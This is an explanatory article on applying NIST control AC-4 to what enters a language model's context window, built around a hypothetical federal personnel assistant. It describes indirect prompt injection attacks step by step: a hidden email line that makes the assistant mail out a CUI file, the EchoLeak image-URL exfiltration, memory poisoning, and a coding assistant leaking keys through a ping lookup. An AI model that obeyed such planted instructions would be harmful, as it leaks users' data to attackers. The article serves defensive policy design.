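# How NIST control AC-4 (information flow enforcement) applies to language-model context windows

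## What does AC-4 require, and what is in a context window?

AC-4, "Information Flow Enforcement", is a security control for US federal government computer systems. It requires a system to enforce approved rules about where information may travel, both within the system and between it and other systems. A familiar example is a network gateway that stops sensitive files from leaving. Agencies now also run applications built on large language models, which read text and generate more of it. Such an application puts the agency's instructions, its records and messages from strangers into a single input, the model's context window. AC-4 does not mention models or context windows, so an agency that deploys a model has to decide which movements of text the control governs.

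### SP 800-53 and the authorization to operate

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AC-4 in Special Publication 800-53, a catalog that sorts security and privacy controls into 20 families; "AC" stands for access control. NIST (2020) explains in the fifth revision that federal information systems must use the catalog, including systems that contractors run for agencies. Before a system starts operating, a senior federal employee called the authorizing official must authorize it. This official accepts the risk that remains once the agreed controls are in place and is accountable for it. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) describes the wider process. Much of the evidence for the decision comes from an assessor, the person or team who determines whether each control is implemented correctly, works as intended, and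 produces the desired outcome. A properly independent assessor does not review their own work.

### The control, clause by clause

AC-4 consists of a base control and numbered additions called control enhancements. The enhancements apply only where a baseline, an overlay or the organization selects them. The base control is a single sentence that begins "Enforce approved authorizations for controlling the flow of information". An authorization here is permission for information to move from one place to another, not the authorization to operate. The base control does not specify who approves a flow. For transfers between systems under different security policies, NIST expects the owners or stewards of the information to give guidance at the points where enforcement happens, and transfers between organizations may need a written agreement. On an ordinary reading, someone with the standing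 to approve a flow has done so before the information moves. A model's case-by-case judgment of whether a transfer looks reasonable does not supply that approval.

AC-4 requires enforcement, which takes more than a written rule. NIST's examples include forbidding transfers between connected systems, checking write permissions before accepting information from elsewhere, installing hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, and using a trustworthy mechanism to change the security label on a piece of information (regrading). Agencies may choose their own means, but NIST asks them to consider how far they can trust the filtering and inspection components that enforcement depends on. That advice will matter a good deal when the component is itself a language model.

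The next words are "within the system and between connected systems", so AC-4 applies even to an application that never sends anything to another system. ATO Pathways lists separate rules for the two kinds of flow. *The application must enforce approved authorizations for controlling the flow of information* reproduces the rule for flows within a system, and a companion rule covers flows between interconnected systems. For a language-model application, the requirement is easier to apply to flows between systems, because an email that leaves the agency clearly crosses a boundary. A paragraph that moves from a file store into a model's context, and from there into the wording of a draft, stays inside the system, and people can reasonably disagree about how many flows that makes.

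The AC-4 statement ends with a blank, "organization-defined information flow control policies", which each organization fills in with the policies its flows must follow. The blank matters most to anyone running a model, because NIST treats what the organization writes there as part of the control, and assessors measure the implementation against the completed statement. If an agency's policy covers only network traffic, assessors have nothing in the completed statement to test about a context window. If the policy restricts what outside text may do once a model has read it, the agency must show that it enforces that restriction. Laws, regulations and the agency's own risk assessments constrain what it writes. The agency can also use the control several times with a different policy in the blank each time, which NIST calls iteration.

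It is hard for an agency to write rules for information flows it has not mapped. STIG Viewer's *The application must enforce approved authorizations for controlling the flow of information* (2013), an entry from an older checklist, links an application's flow control to modeling its data flows. A data-flow model of a conventional program might show a web form, a database and a report, but one for a language-model application has to show everything that enters the context.

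NIST follows the control sentence with a longer discussion, but only the control sentence sets requirements. The discussion offers explanation and examples that organizations may use as needed, so a system does not fail AC-4 merely because it lacks a mechanism mentioned there. NIST has not updated either text with language models in mind. The publication page for NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) records a minor release on August 27, 2025, with new and revised controls on software development and updates, but AC-4 is not among the listed changes.

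### Where information may travel and who may read it

The discussion starts by distinguishing flow control from access control. Flow control regulates where information can travel, not who may access it or what readers do with it after it arrives. AC-3, the neighboring control on access enforcement, deals with whether a given user or process may open a given file. For example, an agency's access rules may let an employee open a record on an agency laptop while its flow policy forbids sending the same record across the internet unencrypted.

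NIST gives four examples of flow restrictions. A system can block traffic from outside that claims to come from inside the organization. It can keep export-controlled information from being sent unencrypted to the internet, or refuse web requests that bypass the internal proxy server. It can also limit transfers between organizations according to the structure and content of the data. Some of these rules depend on the information and others on its path, and NIST allows either basis or both.

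In the example of forged traffic, the risk is that something from outside will pass for something from inside and be trusted when it should not be. AC-4 therefore covers bad material coming in as well as sensitive material going out, and language-model applications need both protections.

### How an application fills the context window

An imaginary agency's personnel office uses a language-model assistant. The agency has rated the system at moderate impact, the middle of three federal levels for the harm a breach could do. A personnel specialist types requests to the assistant in plain English. The model can make tool calls, which are requests for the surrounding software to search the office's files or send email. The specialist is answering a query emailed from outside the agency, and she needs an employee's personnel file to do so. The file is marked Controlled Unclassified Information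 (CUI), the government's label for unclassified information that law or policy requires agencies to protect.

Ordinary program code sits between the specialist and the model. Each time the application calls the model, this code assembles a context from segments, each with its own source.

| Segment | Where the text comes from | In the personnel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The application's designer | Instructions on the assistant's role and tone, and on office rules |
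| Tool descriptions | The designer, or the supplier of a tool | What the file search and the email function do, and what details each needs |
| User request | The person at the keyboard | "Check this query against her file and draft an answer" |
| Retrieved document | Whoever wrote the document | The email from outside |
| Tool result | Whatever the tool found | The personnel file marked CUI |
| Stored memory | Notes saved from earlier sessions | A summary of last week's correspondence |

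The system prompt usually comes first. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, describes it as application-specific instructions, which may carry higher trust than other input. Tool descriptions list the tools the model can call. The application then adds the specialist's request and any documents that bear on it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a separate search system finds passages relevant to the request, and the application adds them to the context. The taxonomy gives the example of a financial assistant whose context holds a one-line system prompt, a question about a company's quarterly net income, the assistant's answer, a follow-up question about cash flow, and two retrieved documents on the company's results.

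An assistant that uses tools goes through this process more than once. The model reads the context and produces a tool call, such as a search for the employee's file. The application's code runs the search, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. The model may then produce a draft or another tool call, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. NIST calls software that works this way an "agent". Each round makes the context longer, and the model's earlier outputs become part of its input. Stored memory extends this process across days. If last week's summary repeated a sentence from an outsider's email, the model reads that sentence again this week in a note the assistant wrote.

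A language model accepts only a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. The software therefore converts all these segments into tokens and joins them end to end as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The model uses this sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the computation again. Tokens from the system prompt and from a stranger's email enter the same calculation, which has no separate input for who wrote each token or what authority is behind it.

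To keep the parts distinct, developers put special markers between segments or wrap untrusted text in tags, and they train models to give some segments priority over others. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and models only learn to follow them, with exceptions that nobody can list in advance. NIST attributes many of these applications' weaknesses to this design, in which data and instructions do not arrive through separate channels. The taxonomy compares the flaw to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but the ordinary interface to a language model has no equivalent.

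### Prompt injection

Prompt injection takes advantage of this. NIST defines it as an attack that exploits "the concatenation of untrusted input" with a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The attacker writes text, the application joins it to the rest of the context, and the model follows the attacker's text as though it were an instruction.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user, who types instructions meant to override the designer's. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who never uses the application plants instructions in something it will read, such as a web page, shared document or email, and the main user is often the victim. These definitions come from guidelines that NIST describes as voluntary, so they do not bind an agency as SP 800-53 does, but they give agencies and assessors a common vocabulary.

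The indirect form is the greater worry for the personnel office because its specialist is a trusted employee, but anyone can email its mailbox. In one attack from the taxonomy that closely fits the office, a model inside an email program reads a malicious message and forwards other emails to an inbox that the attacker controls. Attackers can also hide the instructions in a part of the message that a human reader does not see, so the specialist may read the email and notice nothing. Data can also leave by routes other than email. Researchers have made models leak information by placing it in a web address that the attacker controls, and some have exploited the way chat programs fetch images for display. An agency that lists "send email" as the only way data can leave its assistant may have omitted a flow from its map.

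NIST concludes that current mitigations do not fully protect against prompt injection, and suggests that designers may assume it will sometimes succeed when a model reads untrusted sources.

### Two policies for the personnel assistant

Suppose that the agency fills the blank in AC-4 with two policies for this system.

- **Policy 1:** CUI may not go to outside recipients.
- **Policy 2:** Outside text may not cause a send or choose its recipient.

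Policy 1 is about confidentiality. It closely resembles NIST's export-control example because it depends on the destination and on a property of the information, its CUI marking. Policy 2 is about integrity, meaning how far a source may influence what the system does. It most resembles the rule against forged traffic, but a firewall blocks forged traffic before it enters, whereas the assistant has to read the outside email to be useful. Whether this kind of influence counts as a "flow of information" is debatable.

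A system can break either policy without breaking the other. If the specialist absent-mindedly tells the assistant to send a summary of the file to an outside lawyer, the assistant breaks Policy 1 by complying, but not Policy 2, because no outsider's text played a part. If a line in the outside email gets the assistant to send a harmless note about office hours to an address the email's writer chose, the assistant breaks Policy 2, because an outsider has used the agency's mail system to write to a third party in the agency's name. Policy 1 still holds because the note contains no CUI.

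The serious attack violates both limits, on where information may go and on whose words may trigger sending it. The outside email contains a hidden line telling the assistant to find the employee's file and mail it to the attacker's address. When the specialist asks for a draft answer, the application loads the email into the context. The model calls the file search, which adds the file to the context, and then calls the email function with the file's contents in the body and the attacker's address as the recipient. Every access check passes because the specialist has permission for each step. Only a rule enforcing one of the two limits would block the email.

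Read strictly, Policy 2 forbids the assistant from replying to an email's sender, which is an ordinary task for an email assistant. When the specialist tells it to reply, she causes the send, but the address comes from the email's header, which is outside text. The agency should settle this before an assessor arrives. It could require the specialist to confirm the address herself, or it could write an exception for replies to the original sender and accept that a forged sender address would then determine where the reply goes. Either wording can go in the blank, and the assessor will test the system against the one the agency chose.

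## Which parts of AC-4 bind a federal language-model system?

Because the agency rated its personnel assistant at moderate impact, the base control of AC-4 applies by default, but none of its enhancements do. The agency would not have to apply AC-4 if the system were low impact, and would have to add one enhancement, on encrypted information, if it were high impact. The agency, or a body with authority over it, can choose to add further requirements.

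### What NIST selects by default

A baseline is a set of controls that an agency uses as its starting point. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B) has security baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems and a separate privacy baseline. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and OMB Circular A-130, a White House budget office policy, require agencies to implement a minimum set of SP 800-53 controls. Agencies then adjust the baseline to their own systems and risks, which NIST calls tailoring.

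AC-4 has 32 numbered enhancements, two of which NIST has withdrawn. Of the remaining 30, only AC-4(4), "Flow Control of Encrypted Information", appears in any baseline, and only in the high one. The online copy of *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* at myctrl.tools marks AC-4 as moderate and high and AC-4(4) as high. *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), from the Committee on National Security Systems, reproduces NIST's selections in a table and shows no other AC-4 enhancement in a NIST baseline.

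AC-3 (access enforcement) is in all three baselines, but AC-4 is not in the low one. An agency that runs a low-impact chatbot must therefore control who can access its files by default, but AC-4 does not by default require it to control where their contents go. If the agency later lets the chatbot send email, it will have to look beyond the low baseline for a rule on what the chatbot may send.

AC-4(4) requires a system to stop encrypted information from bypassing its flow controls, whether by decrypting the information, blocking it or ending the session. If the personnel assistant were rated high, an encrypted attachment that the inspection software could not open would have to stay out of the context. The enhancement would also matter if an outside company hosted the model, because calls to the model would normally travel over an encrypted connection. The agency would need to inspect the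 assembled context before encrypting it, or decrypt it at a checkpoint on the way out. AC-4(4) adds little once the text is in the context, since the model has to read it unencrypted.

### How an enhancement becomes binding

An agency can add an enhancement through tailoring. It selects the enhancement, fills in any blanks in its text and records the decision in the system's security plan, which the authorizing official approves.

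If the agency decides that the specialist must confirm the recipient's address before the assistant replies to an outsider, it could write that rule into the flow control policy that AC-4 leaves it to define. It could also select AC-4(9), which requires human reviews for flows and conditions that the organization names. The flow might be "email to outside recipients" and the condition "the address came from text the agency did not write". The agency must enforce the confirmation either way, but under AC-4(9) assessors examine the review as a separate requirement.

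Tailoring can also remove controls. For national security systems, CNSS lets an organization drop a control that addresses no risk the system faces, unless law or policy requires it. The organization may not drop a control merely because it is unable to satisfy it. Nobody can yet guarantee that a language model will ignore instructions in an email it reads, but an organization under the CNSS rules could not drop AC-4 for that reason. It could use a compensating control (a substitute safeguard) or record the gap and its risk for the authorizing official to weigh.

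The people who run an assistant may not be the ones who fill in the blanks in AC-4. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System Access Controls (AC) Standard* (2023) combines NIST's controls with values the department has set. An office in a department with such a standard should check whether headquarters has already completed the AC-4 statement before writing its own flow policy.

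Overlays adjust controls for many systems at once. CNSS describes an overlay as "a form of bulk tailoring" in which subject experts agree on controls for a technology, a threat or a kind of information. The overlay includes questions that determine whether it applies to a given system. An enhancement in a mandatory overlay can therefore bind an agency that would not have chosen it.

FedRAMP, the federal program for authorizing cloud services, is an outside body that adds an AC-4 enhancement, AC-4(21), though it does so through its own baselines for several classes of service and not through an overlay. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* places AC-4 in Classes C and D, AC-4(4) in Class D only, and AC-4(21) in both C and D. AC-4(21), which is in none of NIST's baselines, requires a system to separate information flows "logically or physically". It has blanks for the means and for the separations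 required, and FedRAMP fills in neither.

If the agency bought its assistant as a Class C service, the service would have to meet AC-4(21). On a broad reading, the enhancement might forbid putting a stranger's email and a CUI file into the same context. But if the completed statement requires only that the service keep each customer's data separate, the provider can comply even though each customer's context mixes sources. The agency would need to read the completed statement to know what protection it was getting.

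### National security systems

The information security act does not bind national security systems, which follow the CNSS instruction CNSSI 1253. The July 29, 2022 edition adopts NIST's baselines and adds many controls to counter insiders and persistent attackers, but it adds no AC-4 enhancement. It also leaves open the blank in AC-4 for the flow policy, so each organization still writes its own.

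Under the ordinary rules, an agency selects controls by a system's highest rating for confidentiality, integrity or availability. CNSS keeps the three ratings separate and ties AC-4 to confidentiality and integrity. A system rated low for both of those but high for availability is high-impact under the ordinary rules, so both AC-4 and AC-4(4) apply. Under the CNSS rules, neither applies by default.

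CNSS ties AC-4 to both confidentiality and integrity, which fits the personnel assistant's two policies, one on where CUI may go and the other on what outside text may cause. This only modestly supports reading AC-4 as covering both policies, because CNSS does not explain the allocation. Integrity in federal security law also mainly concerns improper changes to information, and a stranger's influence over a model is a less familiar case.

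CNSS also adds AC-16, the control on security and privacy attributes, to its moderate and high baselines, along with two enhancements that cover maintaining attributes and interpreting them consistently. These attributes are the labels that a flow rule could use. AC-4(1), which requires a system to base flow decisions on such labels, is not in the CNSS baselines. An organization may therefore have to label its information without any default requirement to check the labels before a model sends something. It could add that requirement by selecting AC-4(1) or by writing the labels into its flow policy.

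CNSS also flags AC-4 for privacy, with a reminder that personally identifiable information should not enter a system that is not authorized to process it. The system owner must consult the senior privacy official about the flagged control. If the personnel assistant were a national security system, that consultation would have to cover the context window, because the application copies whole personnel files into it.

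| Requirement | NIST's baselines | CNSS, 2022 edition | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-4, base control | Moderate and high | Moderate and high, for confidentiality and integrity | Classes C and D |
| AC-4(4), encrypted information | High | High, for confidentiality and integrity | Class D |
| AC-4(21), separation of flows | None | None | Classes C and D |
| AC-4(1) labels, AC-4(8) filters, AC-4(9) human reviews | None | None | None |

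The CNSS baselines deliberately do not address classified information, information that needs specialized protection under law or policy, or communication across security domains. CNSS refers organizations to separate overlays for these situations. An assistant that reads from both a secret network and an unclassified one would need the Cross Domain Solutions overlay in addition to the baseline shown in the table.

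### Enhancements for cross-domain products

NIST's discussion of AC-4, as reproduced by STIGViewer, helps explain why so few enhancements are in the baselines. NIST writes that enhancements 3 through 32 "primarily address cross-domain solution needs". A cross-domain solution is a product that controls transfers between environments under different security policies. NIST gives the example of a high-assurance guard and says that ordinary commercial products generally lack these capabilities.

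The personnel assistant runs inside one agency system and handles unclassified records, so most of these enhancements were not written for it. Even if the agency selected AC-4(12) through AC-4(15), AC-4(19) and AC-4(23), they would have no effect if the assistant works within a single security domain, because each begins "When transferring information between different security domains". The next section discusses whether two segments of one context could count as different domains.

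Some enhancements in the range also apply outside cross-domain systems. NIST includes AC-4(4) in the baseline for every high-impact system, and FedRAMP applies AC-4(21) to cloud services in general. The requirements for filters in AC-4(8) and human reviews in AC-4(9) do not mention domains. AC-4(1), on labels, and AC-4(2), on protected processing domains, are outside the range. An agency that wants more than the base control can therefore choose among these enhancements without claiming that its assistant crosses a security boundary, though it may have to build the mechanism itself.

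### What NIST has published about AC-4 for AI

The most likely place for NIST to explain AC-4 for language models is a set of overlays it has been planning since 2025. NIST first called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on October 20, 2026, because an executive order of September 29 told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, notes that earlier documents keep their old wording, so both names remain in use.

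The project has five use cases: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The personnel assistant could count as both a generative assistant and a single agent, since it drafts text and calls tools. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an agent system as one that can make decisions and take actions with limited human supervision. How well the assistant fits that description depends on how much the specialist checks before the assistant acts. NIST describes the overlays as an optional resource, so one would bind an agency only if the agency adopted it or a body with authority over the agency required it.

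So far, the only control lists are in an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) released for a workshop in January. The overlay covers systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. NIST assumes that the organization using the overlay has already selected and implemented the moderate baseline, which includes AC-4. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives to this assumption and said it would revisit it.

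AC-4 is in neither of the two lists of controls in NIST's outline. The first list has the eleven controls and enhancements that NIST works through, including AC-6 on least privilege and SC-7(10) on preventing exfiltration. The second has nearly fifty further candidates, including AC-3, SI-10 on checking inputs and SI-15 on filtering outputs.

The baseline assumption only partly explains why this outline has no new guidance for AC-4. AC-6 is also in the moderate baseline, yet NIST drafted new guidance for it, advising organizations to limit service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. However, NIST says the list is incomplete, and the outline covers predictive systems. A system that predicts pump failures does not read email from strangers and decide whether to send email itself. The outline is therefore poor evidence of what NIST will include for generative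 systems or agents.

NIST plans separate volumes for those systems, NISTIR 8605B for generative AI and NISTIR 8605D for agents. The schedule has slipped. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft for one use case early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it aimed to publish drafts of the introductory and predictive volumes by the third quarter of that fiscal year (April to June 2026) and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides from May 5, lists the first two volumes as still being drafted. The project page, updated on October 20, lists no draft of 8605B or 8605D and nothing newer than the January outline.

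The catalog has not filled the gap, since NIST left AC-4 unchanged in the minor release of August 2025, numbered 5.2.0.

Two other NIST efforts could eventually help. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received more than 500 responses to a request for information on agent security, and NIST plans to use them in the overlay for agents. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), another part of NIST, has proposed a project on identity and authorization for agents. In the draft paper behind the project, NIST asks how agents should identify themselves and whether their permissions should adapt as they work, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

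One aim of the NCCoE project resembles the personnel assistant's second policy. NIST wants to track the provenance, or origin, of user prompts and data inputs to support policy decisions about an agent's actions. Software with that record could, for example, refuse to send an email because the recipient's address came from an outsider's message. The slides present this as an area of interest and do not connect it to AC-4. The project standards they list, such as OAuth, mostly concern identity and access.

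## What counts as an information flow when sources share one context?

AC-4 covers flows "within the system", but it does not define a flow precisely enough to settle whether adding a paragraph of an email to a model's context counts as one. Three readings are plausible. Under the boundary reading, only transfers between components or networks are flows, and the model is a single process whose inner workings fall outside AC-4. Under the assembly reading, each segment entering the context and each output leaving it is a flow within the system. Under the influence reading, a flow exists wherever one segment can change an output or an action.

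These readings are analytical, not official. NIST does not choose among them in its catalog, and it has not yet published drafts of the overlays where it might. In practice, an agency can largely choose for itself when it writes its flow policy.

### A published mapping of a real attack

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads an organization's email and files. An attacker could email an employee instructions disguised as ordinary business text, and Copilot would load the email into its context when the employee later asked about internal matters. Copilot's answer would then include an image whose web address contained internal data. The employee's chat program would automatically fetch the image through a Microsoft Teams service it was allowed to contact, which passed the data to the attacker. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw in January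 2025. Microsoft fixed it that May and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

The attack needed information to flow both into and out of the context. Willison (2025), a developer who writes about prompt injection, lists three conditions for this type of attack: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) match each step of the attack to SP 800-53 controls. They put the email's arrival under SI-10 (input validation), SI-8 (spam protection) and SI-4 (monitoring), and its retrieval into Copilot's context under AC-6 (least privilege). They cite AC-4 only for the steps that could carry data out (the link, the image and the Teams service), always alongside SC-7 (boundary protection).

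This mapping fits the boundary reading but supports it only weakly. Reddy and Gujral do not argue for their assignments, and they worked from public accounts without reproducing the attack. In addition, the first defense they recommend is to keep outside emails out of prompts that contain internal documents, which would be a flow rule on the assembly reading.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes a similar distinction when analyzing a similar attack. A malicious document or web page planted instructions in ChatGPT's stored memory, and the application then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. The paper classifies the planting as tampering with a trusted component and the leak as an information flow failure. These categories are based on general security principles, not on an interpretation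 of SP 800-53.

### The boundary reading

Most of NIST's examples of enforcement, such as one-way hardware and devices that filter network traffic, fit the boundary reading. It also gives some meaning to "within the system", since a transfer from a file store to an application is internal and still counts as a flow. It would also be convenient for assessors, who could list the components, find the connections between them, and try to send forbidden data across each one.

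In the personnel office, the agency could enforce Policy 1, which keeps CUI from outside recipients, by filtering outgoing mail. The filter would work as long as it could recognize CUI. If the model summarized the personnel file and left off the marking, the filter would have to identify CUI from the wording alone.

Policy 2, which prohibits outside text from triggering an email or choosing its recipient, is harder to enforce at the mail server. The server receives a message from an authorized mailbox, with no record of whose text the address came from. The agency could allow mail only to approved recipients, but then the office could not answer most members of the public.

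Under the boundary reading, whether a flow exists also depends on how engineers divided up the software. If the model runs on its own server, the whole context crosses from one component to another and counts as a single flow with mixed contents. If the model runs inside the application's process, the context crosses no boundary and doesn't count as a flow, although the model reads the same text and the risk is the same.

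Even where the boundaries are clear, data can leave by a path that the agency has approved for something else. EchoLeak used the Teams service this way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a comparable leak from Claude Code, a coding assistant. Instructions hidden in a code file made the assistant read secret keys and then run "ping", a network test command that needed no human approval. The command triggered a lookup of a domain name that contained the secrets, which sent them out. Both leaks crossed a boundary and so count as flows on this reading, but an agency would have had to anticipate them to write a rule that stopped them.

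### The assembly reading

The best textual support for the assembly reading is in the enhancements. In discussing AC-4(1), NIST describes a dataset of personal information tagged with restrictions against combining it with other types of data. The system would not allow that dataset to flow to the restricted one, so in NIST's example, combining two bodies of information involves a flow. NIST also says the separation required by AC-4(21) can keep information from being "commingled while in transit". It would be odd for "flow" to have a broader meaning in an enhancement than in the control it adds to.

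The reading also fits how the application works. NIST describes controlling flows between "designated sources and destinations" within systems. The application can usually identify each segment's source, and the ordinary code that appends the segment to the context could check a rule first.

Putting a stranger's email beside a personnel file in a model's context matters more than an ordinary copy in memory, because a language model reads everything in its context together, whereas a conventional program can keep two variables apart for as long as it runs. This difference weakens one argument that a defender of the boundary reading could make, which is that a context is only working memory. Conventional programs constantly copy data between variables, and nobody lists each variable as a destination. NIST also distinguishes information at rest from information in process or in transit, and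 text that a model is reading is arguably in process.

On this reading, the agency could forbid CUI and outside email from entering the same context. That would prevent the attack in which a hidden instruction makes the assistant mail out the file, but the specialist could no longer use the assistant to answer the email from the file, which is her job.

Alternatively, the agency could allow the mixture and restrict what the assistant may do afterwards. In his talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler argues that people can trust a model only as much as its least trusted input. He recommends changing a model's privileges according to what enters its context. After reading an outside email, the personnel assistant might still be allowed to draft messages but not to send them.

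The assembly reading still leaves out which source supplied the recipient's address, which Policy 2 needs. Suppose the specialist types an outside address herself and the assistant sends a harmless note there. In another case, a hidden line in the email supplies the address. Both times, the same kinds of segment entered the context and an email came out. A rule based only on what entered and left would treat the two cases alike, so it would have to block both, allow both or ask the specialist to confirm both.

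### The influence reading

A segment influences an output if replacing that segment, with everything else unchanged, could change the output. A model computes each token from all the text before it, so any segment could in principle influence anything the model writes. Defining information flow as influence is therefore the broadest reading.

It covers the choice of recipient in Policy 2 and also leaks in which the model copies nothing. Suppose an outsider asks for a reference for an employee whose file records a disciplinary case, and the assistant drafts a curt refusal where it would normally draft a warm letter. The draft contains no words from the file, but a reader who knows the office's habits can learn something about its contents.

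NIST's text partly supports this reading. NIST lists SC-31, on covert channel analysis, as a control related to AC-4. A covert channel carries information through a feature of a system that was not meant to carry it, such as how long an operation takes, so NIST's idea of a flow is broader than copying. But NIST's discussion of AC-4 is about where information "can travel", and it bases flow decisions on the information or its path. An email that sways a choice has not obviously traveled to the result. Covert channel analysis is also a separate control, which NIST considers meaningful mainly where information might leak across security domains.

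A bigger difficulty is that the office wants the outside email to have some influence, since the draft answer ought to depend on the question in it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, separates what influenced a decision from what supports it. In its example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. An agency that adopts the influence reading would likewise have to name the effects it forbids. Policy 2 does this, and it allows outside text to shape the wording of a reply.

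Nobody has a dependable way to separate the influences on a model's output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open research problem because models mix all their inputs. The paper proposes enforcing rules at the "action boundary", the interfaces where an agent opens files, runs commands, uses the network or updates stored data. An agency could use that idea without adopting the boundary reading by writing a policy about influence and having ordinary code apply a stricter, simpler rule when the agent sends data.

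### An inventory of flows

An agency needs a list of the movements it might have to control, whichever reading it prefers. Brauchler recommends a matrix with the sources of a model's input along one side and the "sinks" that consume its output along the other. Each cell lists what an attacker could achieve by controlling that source and reaching that sink. In his example, an attacker who can get text from a document database into the formatting of a chat window can steal the conversation. In a matrix for the personnel assistant, the attack that Policy 2 addresses belongs in the cell for "outside email" and "email function", and the leak that Policy 1 addresses belongs in the cell for "personnel file" and "email function".

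The table applies the three readings to the movements that a list is most likely to need.

| Movement | Boundary reading | Assembly reading | Influence reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved file or email | A flow from the store to the application | A separate flow for each document | Also covers whatever the document changes |
| Tool descriptions | A flow only if they arrive from another component | A flow when they enter the context | Also covers their effect on which tool the model calls |
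| Stored memory | A flow if the notes are in a separate store | One flow when the model writes a note, another when it reads it back | Also covers an outsider's effect on the note |
| Prompt cache | A flow if the cache is a separate component | Leaves out the cached copy | Leaves out timing, unless timing counts as an output |
| Logs | A flow if the logs are stored elsewhere | Covers logged outputs, but copied inputs are easy to miss | Covers them only if a log entry counts as an output |
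| Tool arguments | A flow when the call reaches another component | A flow when the model produces them | Also covers which source determined them |
| Links and images | A flow when the user's program fetches the address | A flow when the model writes the address | Also covers the text that caused the model to write it |

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like part of the software, but they enter the context like any other text. If an outside supplier wrote them, the context contains the supplier's text alongside the agency's instructions. Tool arguments need care even for tools that only read data. For example, a web search for an employee's name and medical condition sends CUI to the search company.

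Stored memory can split an attack into two stages, because an outsider's sentence can survive in a note after the original message has left the context. If the notes are in a separate store, the boundary reading covers both writing the note and reading it back. But when the model reads the note, the text seems to come from the agency's own system, so a rule for outside text will miss it unless the note records where the text came from.

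A prompt cache stores the model's computation on the opening of a context, so later calls with the same opening run faster. If different users share a cache, the speed of a response could reveal that someone else recently sent the same text. No segment moves from one user's context to the other's, so this does not count as a flow under the assembly reading. It looks more like a covert timing channel. NIST accepts that designers usually cannot eliminate covert channels without significantly reducing performance.

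Detailed logs make suspicious activity easier to spot, but they also copy sensitive data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to log enough to detect such activity, which may mean a model's full input and output. In the personnel office, a full log would contain a second copy of every personnel file the assistant reads, possibly stored where more people can open it. The agency should list that copy as a flow of CUI and decide who may read the log. Wang and colleagues catalog the records that an agent's run produces, including search queries, memory operations and messages between agents. An agency could check its own inventory against their list.

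### Information flow, access control or input validation?

An agency might agree that the hidden line in the email is dangerous but argue that AC-4 is the wrong control for it, because SI-10, AC-6 or AC-3 could apply instead.

SI-10 requires a system to check the validity of inputs that the organization specifies. NIST warns that attackers can insert commands into the input an application uses to build a message, so that the receiving component interprets data as control information. This warning comes close to describing prompt injection. Enhancement SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources, approved formats or both, and SI-10(6) requires a system to prevent "untrusted data injections". For both enhancements, NIST lists AC-3 and AC-6 as related controls but not AC-4. On the text alone, there is a strong case for treating the hidden instruction as a failure of input validation.

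The checks NIST describes work best on inputs with a definable format. NIST's example is a field that accepts numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects "387" and "abc". A format check can't distinguish an honest email asking for a file from a dishonest one, because both are valid English. For SI-10(6), NIST suggests an interface that keeps data separate from code, or special characters that mark which data the receiving software should trust.

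David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) why those remedies do not carry over to language models. Separating commands from data stops SQL injection because a database engine processes the two differently. A language model only predicts the next token and makes no such distinction. In his example, a recruitment system uses a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it.

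Developers can train a model to favor its instructions, mark the untrusted text or try to detect attacks. David C accepts that these measures can make attacks harder but doubts that any can remove the risk. He especially distrusts blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. His claim that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated is a judgment about current models, not a proof. It is consistent with NIST's advice to assume that some attacks will succeed.

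David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused deputy attack, someone who lacks a privilege tricks a program that has it into using it for them. This description supports treating the problem as one of access. AC-6 allows users, and processes acting for them, only the access they need for their tasks. If the specialist needs only a draft, the agency can remove the assistant's email function, so the hidden line can no longer make it send anything. David C also passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then open the personnel file at all, so the specialist's task would again be impossible.

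The base version of AC-3 does little here, because the specialist has permission for every step. AC-3(3), on mandatory access control, also limits what users and programs may do with information they have already obtained. NIST's examples are Bell-LaPadula, which protects confidentiality and roughly corresponds to Policy 1, and Biba, which protects integrity and roughly corresponds to Policy 2. NIST considers AC-3(3) most applicable where a rule restricts access to CUI or classified information and some users lack authorization for all of it. AC-3(3) is an enhancement, so it applies only if someone selects it.

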